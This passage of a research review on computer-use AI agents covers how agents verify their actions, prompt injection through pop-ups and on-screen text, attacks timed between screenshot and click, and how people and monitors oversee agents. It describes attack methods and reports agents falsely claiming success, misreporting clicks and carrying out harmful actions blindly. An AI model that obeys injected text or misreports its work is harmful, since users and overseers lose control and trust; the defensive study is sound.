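The best F1 was 0.96 for identifying clicks and 0.76 for drags. The click score is less impressive because 70.8% of the actions were clicks, so a model that always answered "click" would have an F1 of 0.83 (precision 0.708, recall 1). Key commands were harder, with a best F1 of 0.66, and no model named the exact keys more than 46.4% of the time. This weakness matters when an agent saves its work with Ctrl+S, which may change almost nothing on the screen.

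A real agent doesn't have to guess which action it took, because the harness records it. The test is therefore indirect evidence, but a model that can't recognise the effect of a drag will probably also struggle to notice when its own drag has no effect.

### False success and endless repetition

An agent that misjudges a result may treat a failed action as successful and carry on, or it may keep repeating an action that makes no progress.

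An agent's harness can wrongly report that an action worked. Shao and colleagues found a helper function in Skyvern, an open-source web agent, that performs an action and returns "completed=True" without looking at the page again. If the agent clicked a disabled Submit button through such a helper, the model would still be told that the click succeeded. Another agent in their collection, gemini-browser, reported saving a file that it never wrote.

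In the paper's clearest case of repetition, computer_use_ootb kept reopening a dropdown called "Numbers Covered" because each screenshot closed it. The screenshots were accurate, but nothing in the harness detected that the same step had already failed. Harness faults that let an agent continue without making progress affected 26 of the 40 agents, more than any other type of fault.

On ordinary tasks, agents seem to wrongly declare success much more often than they get stuck in loops. In *VLAA-GUI*, Han, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 361 OSWorld tasks. Without its completion checks, the agent wrongly declared 105 tasks done, which accounted for 95.5% of its failures. Without its loop detector, only 12.1% of its failed tasks contained a loop.

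In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) ran 519 web tasks once normally and once with an added obstacle, such as a slow server, a click that the page ignores or a false "Saved" message. A competent user could still complete every task. Six agents that received pages as text usually failed by stopping too early, though this pattern can change when an agent has only screenshots. Of the obstructed runs that the six agents declared finished, 54–85% had failed, depending on the model.

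Of three agents that used only screenshots, the ones built on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 failed mostly by repeating an action, while the one built on GPT-5.4 more often stopped early. All three had trouble operating the pages even without obstacles, so the repetition may come from difficulty clicking as much as from failing to check whether an action worked.

The obstacles lowered the text agents' pass rates by 22.9 percentage points on average, compared with 10.0 points for people attempting a subset of the tasks for the first time. Text agents failed 70% of their runs with one common type of obstacle, in which the server reported success but changed nothing. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for instance, submitted a product return, received the false confirmation and stopped at step five without opening the order to check its status. The obstacles were meant to trip agents up, so these failure rates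 don't apply to everyday use.

### Saying in advance what should change

One remedy is for the agent to write down the result it expects before it acts. Before clicking Submit, it might write "a confirmation page with a claim number appears". It then compares the next screenshot with that prediction before choosing another action.

Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Act Blindly*, trained two small phone agents, called VeriGUI, to check whether their actions had worked. They simulated failures by showing the model the screen from before an action, with a history that listed the action as already done, so the correct verdict was "no change". A later stage of training penalized a false claim of success four times as heavily as a false claim of failure.

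They tested agents on similar cases, in which an action had apparently had no effect:

| Model | Repeated the failed action | Chose a correct recovery |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 11.0% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15.0% | 37.0% |
| UI-TARS-7B | 13.4% | 45.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the base for VeriGUI-3B | 30.0% | 35.0% |
| VeriGUI-3B | 24.3% | 51.1% |
| VeriGUI-7B | 15.6% | 52.5% |

GPT-5.1 seldom repeated the failed action but rarely found the right alternative. It was also poor at hitting targets in the study's other phone tests, so bad aim may partly explain its low recovery rate. Training the 3B model only on successful steps lowered its recovery rate from 35.0% to 29.7%, while training it on both successes and failures raised the rate to 45.5%.

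This method is weakest when an action fails but still changes the screen. Both the training and the test assume that a failed action leaves the screen unchanged. If the agent presses "Save draft" instead of "Submit", a new message appears, and a model trained this way might mistake that message for confirmation that the form was submitted. VeriGUI also improved on live phone and web tasks, where failures are more varied, but its training covered more than checking whether actions worked, so the gain isn't clear evidence that it can detect these harder failures.

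An agent can also state conditions for the whole task. VLAA-GUI turns the instruction into a list of results that should be visible on the screen, and the agent may stop only when they all hold and a second model call agrees. In one example, the task is to turn faint slide numbers red, which an agent in *CUADebug* wrongly reported as finished. VLAA-GUI rejected the agent's first claim that it had finished because the numbers were still grey and the file was unsaved. It rejected the second because the file was still unsaved, then accepted the result after the agent pressed Ctrl+S.

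The completion checks had a small effect over the 361 tasks. False claims of completion fell from 105 to 91 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 102 to 100 with Gemini 3 Flash. With a limit of 50 steps, Gemini 3 Flash scored 66.0% without the checks and 63.1% with them, perhaps because responding to them used up steps it needed for the task.

A list of conditions also covers only what its author thought to check. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that adds unrequested items to a shopping cart and argues that finding such side effects requires a separate review of the trajectory. On the expense form, the condition "the amount is $48,200 and the date is 5 October" would hold even if the agent had also ticked "Charge to client" by mistake.

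### Checking the saved file

If the result is a file, the agent can check it by reading the file instead of the screen. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness from Huawei with a tool that reads values, fonts and colours directly from the saved document. After a successful click or key press, the harness returns a new screenshot of the window and a mark confirming only that it delivered the input.

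With Claude Opus 5, this harness scored 93.5% on OSWorld-Verified, compared with 83.4% for Anthropic's own agent using the same model. The two agents differ in many ways, so Yu and colleagues also tested some of the checks separately by rerunning 49 tasks without the automatic pictures, the marks and a check that the right window was active. The agent failed two more tasks, but the missing checks caused neither failure.

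The agent compensated for the missing pictures by asking to see the screen more often. On tasks in the image editor GIMP, it did so 195 times instead of 61, and the estimated cost rose by 57%. The automatic checks therefore made verification cheaper but didn't clearly make the agent more successful. The file reader was available in both versions, so the comparison doesn't show how much it helps.

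*OSWorld-Science* (2026), a benchmark of scientific software, suggests that an agent can miss a failure if it checks only the values on the screen. In five of the benchmark's 168 runs, those values were correct but the report file was missing, cut short or in an invalid format.

Reading the file doesn't help if the agent has misunderstood the request. In one of Yu and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to convert uppercase text to lowercase. It changed only the passages written entirely in capitals, then opened the saved file and confirmed that those passages had changed. But the reference answer had every letter in lowercase.

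An agent can also check its work and ignore the result. In one OSWorld-Science run, an agent recalculated a stored force, got 1271.7444 newtons again, and moved on to the next stage without resolving the conflict between this value and another. The benchmark's analysis concludes that a check helps only if the agent lets the result override its own view of its work.

An expense portal usually leaves no file to inspect, so the closest check is to reopen the claim from the list of submitted claims, which makes the page load the stored values from the server. This would reveal a false confirmation message or a claim saved only as a draft, but not a total that the agent had misread from the chart.

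A check that relies on the screen can still fail if the screenshot comes too early. Yu and colleagues' harness waits 0.8 seconds before taking a new screenshot, but in the OSWorld runs that Su and colleagues timed with another agent, the screen usually took longer than that to settle. Some of the harness's screenshots are therefore likely to show a screen that is still changing, and the agent may have to look again.

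### Catching repeated screens

A harness can detect many loops without understanding the task. VLAA-GUI does this by comparing recent actions and screenshots. If the agent performs the same action on the same target twice with no visible change, it has to switch methods, for example from clicking to a keyboard shortcut. If the same screen appears three times, the agent has to change its whole approach.

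The loop detector cut the share of steps that Gemini 3 Flash wasted in loops from 4.9% to 2.8%. With 50 steps per task, removing the detector lowered the model's score by 4.2 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 looped less often, and with 100 steps per task, removing the detector lowered its score by only 0.04 points.

Yu and colleagues' harness counts failed calls instead of unchanged screens. It prompts the model to change approach after an identical call fails in the same way three times, and blocks the call after six such failures. This misses an agent that moves its click one pixel to the side each time. It would also miss the "Numbers Covered" loop, because every click on the dropdown succeeded and the menu closed afterwards. VLAA-GUI's comparison of screens would probably catch that loop after the second attempt.

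Comparing screens requires deciding how much change counts. A detector that reacts to every pixel will treat a running clock as progress, but one that ignores small differences may miss a newly checked box and lead the agent to try again, which would uncheck it. A screen can also stay the same for a good reason, such as a slow upload.

*CANDID* (2026) has a model review the recent trajectory before the next action runs. The model must report either what visibly changed or "no visible progress", and it can tell the agent to switch strategy. This could catch loops in which the actions vary slightly, but it depends on the model detecting small changes, which the models in *DiffSpot* often failed to do.

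Retrying an action with another method is usually harmless, but it can be a mistake after the agent clicks Submit. If the portal accepted the claim but the page didn't change, pressing Enter could file the claim a second time. Before trying again, the agent should look for the claim in the list of submitted claims.

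## What happens when someone else changes what the agent sees?

The weaknesses that cause accidents also give outsiders a way to influence the agent. Someone could deliberately cover a button, for example, much as UI-TARS-desktop's status window accidentally covered a send button. The agent chooses its actions from a picture of the screen, so anyone who can change part of that picture may be able to change what the agent does. On the web, that can include a site's owner, its advertisers, and anyone who posts a review or sends an email that the agent opens.

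A pop-up can distract the agent from its task, and text on a page can look like an instruction from the user. The screen can also change after the agent has looked at it, so a click that was right for the earlier screen lands on something else. In that case the model may have made no mistake, and making it more sceptical of what it reads won't help.

### Pop-ups and other distractions

Everyday disturbances can mislead agents even when nobody designed them as traps. *AgentHijack* adds such disturbances to OSWorld tasks, and UI-TARS-1.5-7B sometimes clicked a pop-up even when the button it needed was fully visible. It also kept trying to work without a network connection. An attacker could exploit the same persistence with a fake loading page and keep the agent busy indefinitely, unless the harness limits how long it can run.

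Pop-ups are more dangerous when their text fits the task. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested each agent three times on each of 50 desktop tasks with such pop-ups. An attack counted as successful if the agent clicked the option to trust the message. This happened at least once in 94% of tasks for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 44% for Claude 4.5 Opus, and 92–100% for six open models.

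The risk in a single attempt is lower. If every attempt has the same chance p of going wrong, then:

chance of at least one success for the attacker in three attempts = 1 − (1 − p)³

A result of 44% implies a probability of about 18% per attempt, and 94% implies about 61%. If some tasks are riskier than others, the average probability per attempt is higher than these estimates, but no higher than 44% and 94% respectively. All these models are also much less capable than those of late 2026.

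An agent that ignores pop-ups may still miss subtler changes. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (2026), GPT-5.1 resisted pop-ups and banners but consistently failed to notice altered prices or a redirect to another web address. On the expense errand, such an agent might close a suspicious pop-up and then enter the claim on a fake copy of the company's portal.

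Agents can't ignore every pop-up, because many sites require visitors to answer a cookie notice before they can continue. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) shows that a fake cookie notice can divert even an agent with a system-level defence, since dealing with such notices is part of the agent's job.

The newest results, from October 2026, come from *ANGLER* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight web agents on nine simulated sites. The attacks used page text, pop-ups, distracting elements, advertisements and additions to the user's own prompt. They succeeded in 20.4% of runs and cut the agents' success rate on their real tasks from 61.9% to 44.4%, a relative drop of more than a quarter.

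The attacker in this study learned from earlier attempts. Without that learning, it succeeded in only 15.2% of runs, so a test with a fixed set of attacks can make agents look safer than they are. But the 20.4% includes attacks through the user's prompt, so it doesn't measure the danger from the screen alone.

### On-screen text that poses as an instruction

A model converts both the employee's request and the screenshot into tokens and processes them together, so it may follow instructions in the screenshot as well as the request. Developers call this prompt injection. For example, if a web page tells the agent to forward a document, the agent may do so as if the employee had asked.

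Buttons and forms are full of commands, so filtering out every command on a page wouldn't work. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) describes a guard, a separate model that reads the page before the agent acts. The guard is instructed to accept ordinary wording such as "Add to cart" and to treat text as suspicious only if following it would pull the agent away from the user's request. One version rewrites the suspect text as a short command, then compares that command with the request without looking at the screenshot. On the expense form, the guard would accept "Attach your receipts" but should flag "Send this claim to the address below."

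That comparison is much harder if the text looks like part of the task. *WebTrap* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested text that described the attacker's goal as a necessary step towards the user's. On long browsing tasks, the attack succeeded in 66.67% of runs. In 47.62% of runs, the agent achieved the attacker's goal and then finished the user's task.

In about 71% of the successful attacks, the agent still completed the user's task. An employee who checked only that the portal had received the claim would see nothing wrong. Liu and colleagues also found that as browsing went on, agents became more likely to continue on their current path and worse at judging whether it was the right one.

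### Changes between looking and clicking

Xu tested deliberate changes made between the agent's observation and its action, a gap that averaged 6.5 seconds in the OSWorld runs. The tests assumed that the attacker could already run programs on the same computer, which is a demanding condition. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.6 with and without PUSV, which takes a fresh screenshot just before each click to check the screen.

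| Change after the screenshot | Clicks redirected without PUSV | Changes caught by PUSV |
|---|---|---|
| Banner in a corner | 0 of 45 | 45 of 45 |
| Dialog in the centre | 0 of 45 | 45 of 45 |
| Window over the whole screen | 30 of 45 | 45 of 45 |
| Window over the button | 45 of 45 | 45 of 45 |
| Invisible change to the page | 45 of 45 | 1 of 45 |

When a window appeared over the "Place Order" button, one model clicked the window every time. It had read the original page correctly and chosen the right point, and it reported afterwards that it had clicked the button. GPT-4o clicked the same window 57.8% of the time and Qwen3.6-Plus never did, but only because they aimed slightly lower. A window in a different place would have received their clicks too.

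PUSV stopped all 180 visible changes and added less than 0.1 seconds per click. Half of the changes were corner banners and central dialogs, which never redirected a click, although the dialogs usually kept the agent from continuing. Stopping the other 90 is more impressive because they were of the two kinds that did redirect clicks.

PUSV makes several comparisons before a click. The first gives a similarity score for a patch of 160 × 160 pixels around the target, with 1 for identical images. PUSV cancels the click if the score is below 0.92. Harmless changes scored at least 0.97. The window over the button scored 0.54 on average, but its highest score was 0.89, only 0.03 below the cutoff.

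A banner in the corner doesn't change that patch, so PUSV also cancels the click if more than 0.2% of the pixels outside it have changed. On a 1920 × 1080 screen, that is about 4,100 pixels, or a square 64 pixels wide. A live dashboard can easily exceed this limit even when there is no attack. PUSV raised no false alarms in 30 harmless trials, but with so few trials the true false-alarm rate could be almost 10%.

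### Why a better picture wouldn't help

PUSV caught one of the 45 changes that altered what a click would do but left the page looking the same. It caught that one only because the browser happened to redraw something elsewhere on the page.

If the two screenshots contain the same pixels, comparing them gives the same result as for an untouched page. A stricter threshold would only add false alarms, and a more capable vision model would have no additional information to use. To detect the change, the harness needs a source of information about the interface other than the screenshot.

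### Checking the page's structure

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built such a check for browsers in *Atomicity for Agents*. The attacker they consider only needs to control a website that the agent visits. They tested ten open-source agents on nine artificial pages and five real sites. Some pages changed their layout before the click. Others changed a value, such as raising a ticket price from $500 to $700 when the user's limit was $600, or had a step that expired, such as a one-time code.

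Seven of the ten agents failed in all 14 cases. The other three, which select page elements instead of coordinates, handled all five layout changes but failed the remaining nine cases. Selecting the Buy button by name ensures that the click reaches it, but the ticket may no longer cost $500.

The defence starts recording when the agent observes the page. While the model plans its action, the browser logs elements that appear or disappear, changes to text and important attributes, and changes in the size of visible elements. Just before the action, the harness checks the log. If the log is empty, the action goes ahead; otherwise, the harness cancels it and alerts the user.

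Jiang and colleagues added this defence to one agent, OpenAI's sample application, and ran each case ten times:

| Defence | Cases in which the agent acted on an outdated page |
|---|---|
| None | 14 of 14 |
| Warning about page changes in the system prompt | 14 of 14 |
| Check of the page's structure before each action | 0 of 14 |

The warning made no difference because the model still chose its action from the old page. The structural check added less than 0.05 seconds per step and left a gap of about 0.13 seconds before the action, roughly 1.3% of a ten-second planning time. An attacker would also find it hard to time a page change to fall within this gap, because the model's planning time varies.

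The zero in the last row means that the agent never carried out the wrong action, not that it completed the task. If a one-time code expires, for example, cancelling the login still leaves the agent logged out. Jiang and colleagues also acknowledge that harmless changes, such as a refreshed advertisement, can cause false alarms. They measured how many attacks the check stopped and how much time it added, but not how often false alarms occur on ordinary pages. Frequent false alarms could lead people to switch the check off.

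A structural check covers only the web page, so it can't detect another program's window appearing over the browser. PUSV can, so Xu recommends combining the two, but leaves the structural part for future work. Attackers may also falsify the second channel. *When Agents See Differently* (2026) examines phone agents whose description of the interface no longer matches the real one, for example because it contains a false notice that the session has expired. The harness can catch some of these mismatches by comparing the channels, as it could with a Cancel button whose hidden label is "Submit".

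Browsers could close the remaining gap. Jiang and colleagues suggest letting an agent attach a condition to a click, such as the target's identity and position. The browser would click only if the condition still held at that moment.

Neither check protects the agent from a pop-up or an instruction that was already on the screen when it looked. The screen doesn't change afterwards, so both checks allow the action.

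### What developers report about on-screen instructions

Developers use training and filters to try to stop prompt injection, and their results improved a lot during 2026. In February, according to VentureBeat, a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

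Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, gives much lower figures. Shade, an automated attacker from the security firm Gray Swan, made 200 attempts in each of 14 computer-use scenarios. Two of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, each in a different scenario. The attacker may have changed since February, so the two sets of figures may not be strictly comparable.

A separate test had 110 browser scenarios with ten attempts each. All results in the table are for models that reason before acting:

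| Model | Computer use, no injection filter | Scenarios with a success | Browser, no safeguards | Browser, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 2.64% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.18% | 1 of 14 | 2.09% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.25% | 4 of 14 | 0.28% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.50% | 6 of 14 | 6.04% | 0.09% |

The browser safeguards check incoming content for injected instructions and separately block dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both. Reasoning also helps. Without it, attacks on Opus 5 in computer use succeeded 3.57% of the time, up from 0.18%. Fable 5.1's filters pass certain requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which carried out the injected instructions in 20 of the 29 successful browser attacks.

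Graphical interfaces still seem to be a weak point. On Gray Swan's benchmark, which covers several kinds of agent, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 4.1% of the time against Fable 5.1 in graphical interfaces, 0.3% in coding and never in other tool use. Their overall success rate was 1.0% against Fable 5.1 and 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest model from another developer in that comparison.

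OpenAI has published less detail. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes the model as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol, but gives no rates. According to ITPro, OpenAI also trains an automated attacker to look for weaknesses, sometimes through attacks that take hundreds of steps. The Decoder reports that the company has conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

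Low rates can also rise when the attacks improve. The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. By September, Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reports, and the rate was 4.8%. The browser test may also be lenient, because its attacks were developed against Claude Opus 4.7 and not adapted to the newer models.

In coding tests, Shade succeeded in 2.68% of its attempts against Opus 5, while a version with longer and more varied training succeeded in 90.93% on the same 40 scenarios. Anthropic considers the stronger attacker unrealistic because it trains on the test scenarios. Gray Swan built it for coding, so it is unclear how much it would raise the 0.07% success rate for computer use.

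## Why does adding sight and action make an agent both more capable and harder to oversee?

An agent that can see and click can use an old expense portal or a drawing program even if the software's developers never planned for automation.

But the agent's commands mean very little on their own. If the expense system had a programming interface, the agent would send a request such as submit_claim(amount=48200, date="2026-10-05"), and the company could write a rule that holds every claim above $40,000 for a manager. An agent working through the screen instead sends click(840, 612), which contains no amount for such a rule to check. To find out what the click does, the overseer has to interpret the screen too, and can misread it just as the agent can.

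### Harmless requests with harmful results

A harmless request can become harmful once the agent sees what is on the screen, so checking the employee's request before the agent starts isn't enough. *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2026) tested this with BLIND-ACT, a benchmark of 90 desktop tasks. In one task, the agent is asked to copy a text file into a comment on someone's post, and the file contains a death threat. The researchers note that an agent would refuse if the threat were in the instruction itself.

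Other tasks leave out something important or contradict themselves. For example, the user asked the agent to run a script that tidies a folder, but the folder contained two scripts. Agents often guessed from the file names and ran one that deleted everything.

A model judged whether each agent pursued the goal without regard to safety, feasibility or context, and whether the agent fully carried out the unwanted action. Its judgments matched human labels 93.75% of the time. The table shows five of the nine models, all from 2025 or earlier.

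| Model | Pursued the goal blindly | Carried out the unwanted action |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | 88.8% | 17.7% |
| GPT-5 | 85.5% | 45.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 57.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65.5% | 35.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63.3% | 38.9% |
| Average of all nine | 80.8% | 41.3% |

Llama-3.2-11B and GPT-5 pursued goals blindly about equally often, but GPT-5 did more than twice as much damage because it was better at operating the computer. Improving an agent's computer skills without also improving its judgement makes it more dangerous.

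The 80.8% average is weak evidence of how often agents behave this way in everyday use, because the researchers refined the tasks until they reliably triggered this behaviour. Telling the agents to consider safety and context lowered the average to 65.2%, and telling them to pause and reflect before each action lowered it to 61.4%.

Newer results are no more reassuring. In April 2026, Ding and colleagues reported that most agents caused the harmful outcome in more than 90% of the tasks in their benchmark of harmless-looking requests. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in 73.0% of tasks, and in 92.7% when it worked in a team of agents. Splitting the task hid its harmful purpose from the model. These models are well behind those of late 2026, so current rates may be quite different.

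Ding and colleagues also found that the models' safety training mostly took effect in the first few steps and rarely afterwards. But on a computer, the decisive evidence may appear much later, for instance when the agent opens the file. An overseer therefore has to monitor the task as it runs, not just approve the request.

### What a log leaves out

A log of clicks is nearly useless without the matching screenshots, and even the screenshots can mislead if they are the wrong size. The model's coordinates refer to the shrunken screenshot it received, so a reviewer who marks (840, 612) on the full-size version will wrongly conclude that the agent missed the Submit button by hundreds of pixels.

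The July 2026 audit in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* gives some idea of how much the pictures matter. It covered 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model reviewed every run, and two groups of people independently reviewed 104 of them, including every run the models disagreed on.

The audit found that 15.3% of the "fail" verdicts were wrong, with an uncertainty range of about 10% to 22%. In 16 runs (10.7%), the agent had completed the task, such as correctly listing five book recommendations from a forum, but the benchmark's checker rejected the result. In another seven runs (4.7%), the task itself was broken, such as finding the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data.

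When the two models judged the same runs without screenshots, GPT-5.5 changed 12 verdicts and Claude changed 13. GPT-5.5 recognised 8 wrongly rejected successes, down from 14 with screenshots, and Claude recognised 6, down from 10. If a benchmark publishes only text logs, its mistakes can therefore go unnoticed.

This is also good support for a reply to the whole argument, that an agent working on the screen gives its overseers more evidence than a text-only system does. A screenshot can show a red error message that no tool reported, and someone without technical training can understand it. In *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), more than a thousand people watched recordings of two agents attempting the same task and judged their work. When three annotators independently labelled 100 of these recordings, their agreement was 0.78 on correctness and 0.68 on safety, on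 a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Screenshots help, but reviewers who have them can still disagree. On the 104 runs in the audit that people reviewed, the two human groups agreed on 85.6% of the verdicts. One group considered 20.2% of the benchmark's verdicts wrong, while Claude considered 7.7% wrong. These runs included the hardest cases, so agreement on ordinary runs is probably higher. In five of the 150 runs, the full record wasn't enough to determine what had happened.

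The audit looked only at recorded failures, so it can't show how often a checker passes a run that failed. That mistake is more serious for an employee who relies on the result. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, measured it by comparing three automatic verifiers with OSWorld's official results. All three used Gemini 3 Flash Preview, the same model as the agent they checked.

| Verifier | Failed runs wrongly passed | Successful runs recognised |
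|---|---|---|
| Model judging the recorded run in one pass | 27.9% | 75.0% |
| Model-written script that inspects the computer | 25.9% | 78.1% |
| VeriCUA, which can do both and choose further checks | 13.9% | 71.3% |

VeriCUA halved the number of false passes. It first explores the application to work out what success would look like, then looks for evidence on each requirement. For example, if a screenshot shows the edited text, VeriCUA can open the saved file to check that the edit was saved. It also verifies the agent's own claim that the task is complete.

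Access to the computer doesn't explain the whole improvement, since the script had access too and did hardly better than the single-pass judge. VeriCUA also declined to give a verdict in 22% of runs, which the table counts as failures. Declining is a reasonable policy for an overseer, but someone still has to check those runs.

### A sound reason for a misplaced click

Many agents give a short reason for an action, and that reason can be sensible even when the coordinates point to the wrong button. A reviewer who reads only the reasons will approve the click, and a checking model may too.

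*A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents*, from June 2026, argues for using a second model to check where a click will land. This critic, HiViG, receives the screenshot with a red X at the proposed position. It identifies the control under the X, predicts what clicking there would do, and compares the predicted result with the user's request. If the action looks wrong, HiViG explains why, and the agent can revise the action before executing it.

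The researchers had to train the critic, HiViG, not to rely on the agent's explanation. They hid the agent's stated reason in 30% of the training examples so that HiViG had to use the picture. Without this step, the guided agent's success rate fell from 51.5% to 47.1% on AndroidLab, a phone benchmark, but didn't change on a web benchmark. Leaving out the red X during training lowered the success rate on both.

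HiViG also keeps a short summary of the agent's progress, meant to stop the agent from repeating itself. Across web, phone and desktop tasks, the full system raised Gemini 3 Flash's average success from 41.4% to 50.4% and Qwen3-VL-32B's from 31.0% to 38.3%. Gemini 3 Flash did slightly or clearly worse with each of the five earlier checking methods in the comparison than with no checking.

On the web tasks, the researchers tested the two parts separately with Gemini 3 Flash:

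| Help from HiViG | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 30.0% |
| Check of each proposed action | 35.1% |
| Summary of progress | 42.9% |
| Both | 45.5% |

The summary helped much more than the check, so these results are better evidence that agents need a good memory than that a second model can catch their bad clicks. The check still added five points, which is worth having if the mistakes it prevents can't be undone.

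HiViG's oversight has limits. The agent can revise an action only once, and the revised action runs without another check. The critic also increased the Qwen agent's average time per step from 8.2 to 17.4 seconds. Because it judges the click on the same screenshot that the agent used, it can't detect whether the screen has changed since then, and the added delay makes such a change more likely.

A second model may also make the same mistakes as the first. HiViG's critic is a Qwen model, and a larger Qwen model generated its training examples. If the agent and its critic both tend to overlook a faint grey shade or a small change on the screen, the critic will approve the agent's error. HiViG helped Gemini 3 Flash slightly more than it helped Qwen3-VL-32B, as one would expect if related models miss the same things, but the difference is too small to prove that they do.

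Even a perfect check of where an agent clicks and types would not catch a misread chart. If the agent misreads a value as 43200 and types it into the Amount field, the number is in the right place and the action fits the request.

### Reviewing 318 screenshots

People can catch errors that a checking model misses, but only if they have time to look. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 steps per task on OSWorld 2.0, so a reviewer who spent five seconds on one screenshot per step would need about 27 minutes per task. At 18 seconds per screenshot, the review would take about as long as a skilled person needs to do the task.

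The reviewer can't rely on error alerts either. Agents often report faulty work as finished, and more than a third of the harness failures that Shao and colleagues confirmed produced no error signal.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people review a computer-use agent's work. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm. The agent, Magentic-UI, shows its plan, a description of each action, and screenshots.

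One task in the first study was to add a pizza to an online shopping cart. One participant also ordered garlic puffs and fries. The log listed three items as added, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser contained only two.

Another task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the correct answer. One participant decided, "I'm just gonna trust it", despite seeing that the agent wasn't on the official website.

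The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished run. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the designs, so the gap is only suggestive, but it is consistent with participants' explanations. They often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable.

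In the third study, the researchers combined the list with links to the relevant screenshots and text. Participants who correctly rejected a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average, compared with 271 in the ordinary interface. Overall accuracy was 77% instead of 73%, a difference that could easily be chance in such a small study. Worryingly, participants who accepted a wrong answer were more confident in it than those using the ordinary interface, at 4.8 rather than 3.6 on a seven-point scale.

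A likely reason is the green tick beside each requirement. The researchers based these ticks on the agent's own account, so they also ticked requirements that the agent wrongly believed it had met. On the expense claim, such an interface could show a tick next to "Enter the third-quarter travel total" when the total was wrong.

Overconfidence also occurs outside screen-based tasks. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an agent on programming tasks and were often highly confident while missing defects that produced no visible failure. They ran generic checks that couldn't have revealed the problem, or saw evidence of the defect and misinterpreted it.

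People who use computer-use agents already do a lot of checking by hand. *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) draws on an analysis of 221 Reddit posts about agents' failures and interviews with 14 users. The failures ranged from misunderstood instructions to clicks on the wrong element and poor handling of errors. Users coped by giving the agent narrower tasks, watching it work, or running it on an isolated system, all of which take effort that the agent was supposed to save. The study selected posts about problems, so it can't show how common those problems are.

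### Do people catch errors when an agent asks for approval?

An agent can also stop and ask before an important action. This saves the employee from watching every step, but it helps only if they read the request and can tell from it when something is wrong.

The best evidence on this comes from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), in which 80 volunteers approved or denied an agent's requests in email, document and purchasing tasks. Half of the requests broke a limit the user had set. In one case, the user wanted the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent asked to send report.csv to the auditor, an approved recipient, but it had earlier copied the raw invoice rows into that file.

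Each volunteer used one of four kinds of approval request and made 12 decisions:

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

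With an ordinary prompt, people approved more than half of the unsafe requests. Giving them more information helped the most. The organised version also states plainly what the action would do, for example, send the auditor a file built from raw invoice rows. Its advantage over the log is less certain, because after statistical adjustment the difference could range from a drop of about 20 points to a rise of about 4.

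Even the best design let through almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. Outside an experiment, people would probably do worse, because most requests are harmless and it is easy to stop expecting a bad one.

The agents in this study used tools with named operations, which makes the consequences of their actions easier to trace. A monitor can record that the agent read the invoice file, wrote report.csv from it and attached the result to an email. If the agent worked through the screen, the monitor would see clicks and keystrokes and would have to work out from the screenshots where the data went. The monitor could make the same reading errors as the agent.

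Frequent approval requests are also a problem. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) surveyed 16 agent users and found that only three read the prompts carefully, while 13 chose "Always Allow" just to stop them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had set the agent to approve its own actions, and in 31, the prompt didn't make the command's effect clear.

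Most of this evidence comes from agents that run commands. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that the most common type of approval prompt, a raw command on a single line, is also the least informative. A prompt asking permission for click(840, 612) would be worse, because even an expert couldn't interpret it.

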